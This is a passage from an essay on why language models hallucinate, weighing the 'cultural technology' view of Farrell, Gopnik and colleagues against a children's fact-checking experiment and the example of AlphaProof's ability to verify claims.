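The proof concerns the model that pretraining produces. The explanation of why hallucinations persist is a claim about incentives, which is plausible but harder to establish because developers also train models in ways that don't involve these tests. The birthday example does show that a model can invent things without having learned anything false. A person who had to name a stranger's birthday would do no better, but the important difference is that she would usually know she was guessing.

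### Cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues explain hallucinations differently in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They say these systems have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generate text and images. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents, and instead group them with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and with markets, which condense what many people know into a price. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine.

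Farrell and colleagues contrast this with people and other animals, who perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, and revise those models as evidence accumulates. Cultural technologies spread the resulting discoveries and would have nothing to spread without them. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) restate the view and build on the earlier argument that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

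An experiment with children supports the contrast. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) had 60 young children judge ten statements about animals. For half of the children, some of the statements were false. All the children then heard that every "zorpie", a kind of alien, has three eyes under its glasses. They could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies before deciding whether to believe it. Children who had heard some false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for those who had heard only true ones.

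In a second experiment, children checked more zorpies the more false statements they had heard, even though each statement came from a different voice. A pretrained network might also become less confident in a claim if it appeared in an unreliable document, as in the example of careful and careless writers. But when the children had doubts, they could look under the glasses for evidence that nobody had reported to them, which a network can't do during pretraining.

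Farrell and colleagues' view is largely right about pretraining, but "no conception of truth" is too strong. Hallucinations are weak evidence for that claim, because even a model trained only on true statements would hallucinate. The probes and the experiment with tagged sources also suggest that networks can partly separate what is true from what is merely common. Farrell and colleagues' comparison with markets suggests a further qualification, that a cultural technology can produce knowledge nobody put into it, since a price can reflect information that no single trader has.

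The strongest reply is that a system can start as a cultural technology and then learn to check claims. AlphaProof began by predicting human text but could later disprove problems that another model had mistranslated, without having to trust the source or count how many documents agreed. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have abilities for finding the truth. They could answer that AlphaProof is a different kind of system, built around a model and a proof checker. But many commercial systems now also combine a language model with tools and training on checked results, so we can no longer determine what the whole system can do from a description of the model alone.

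The strength of this reply depends on what the system can check. A coding agent that doubts a claim about a program can run the program and observe the result. An assistant that doubts a claim about bats can usually only search the web for more testimony. It may find a better source, as a careful reader would, but it still relies on someone else to examine the bats.
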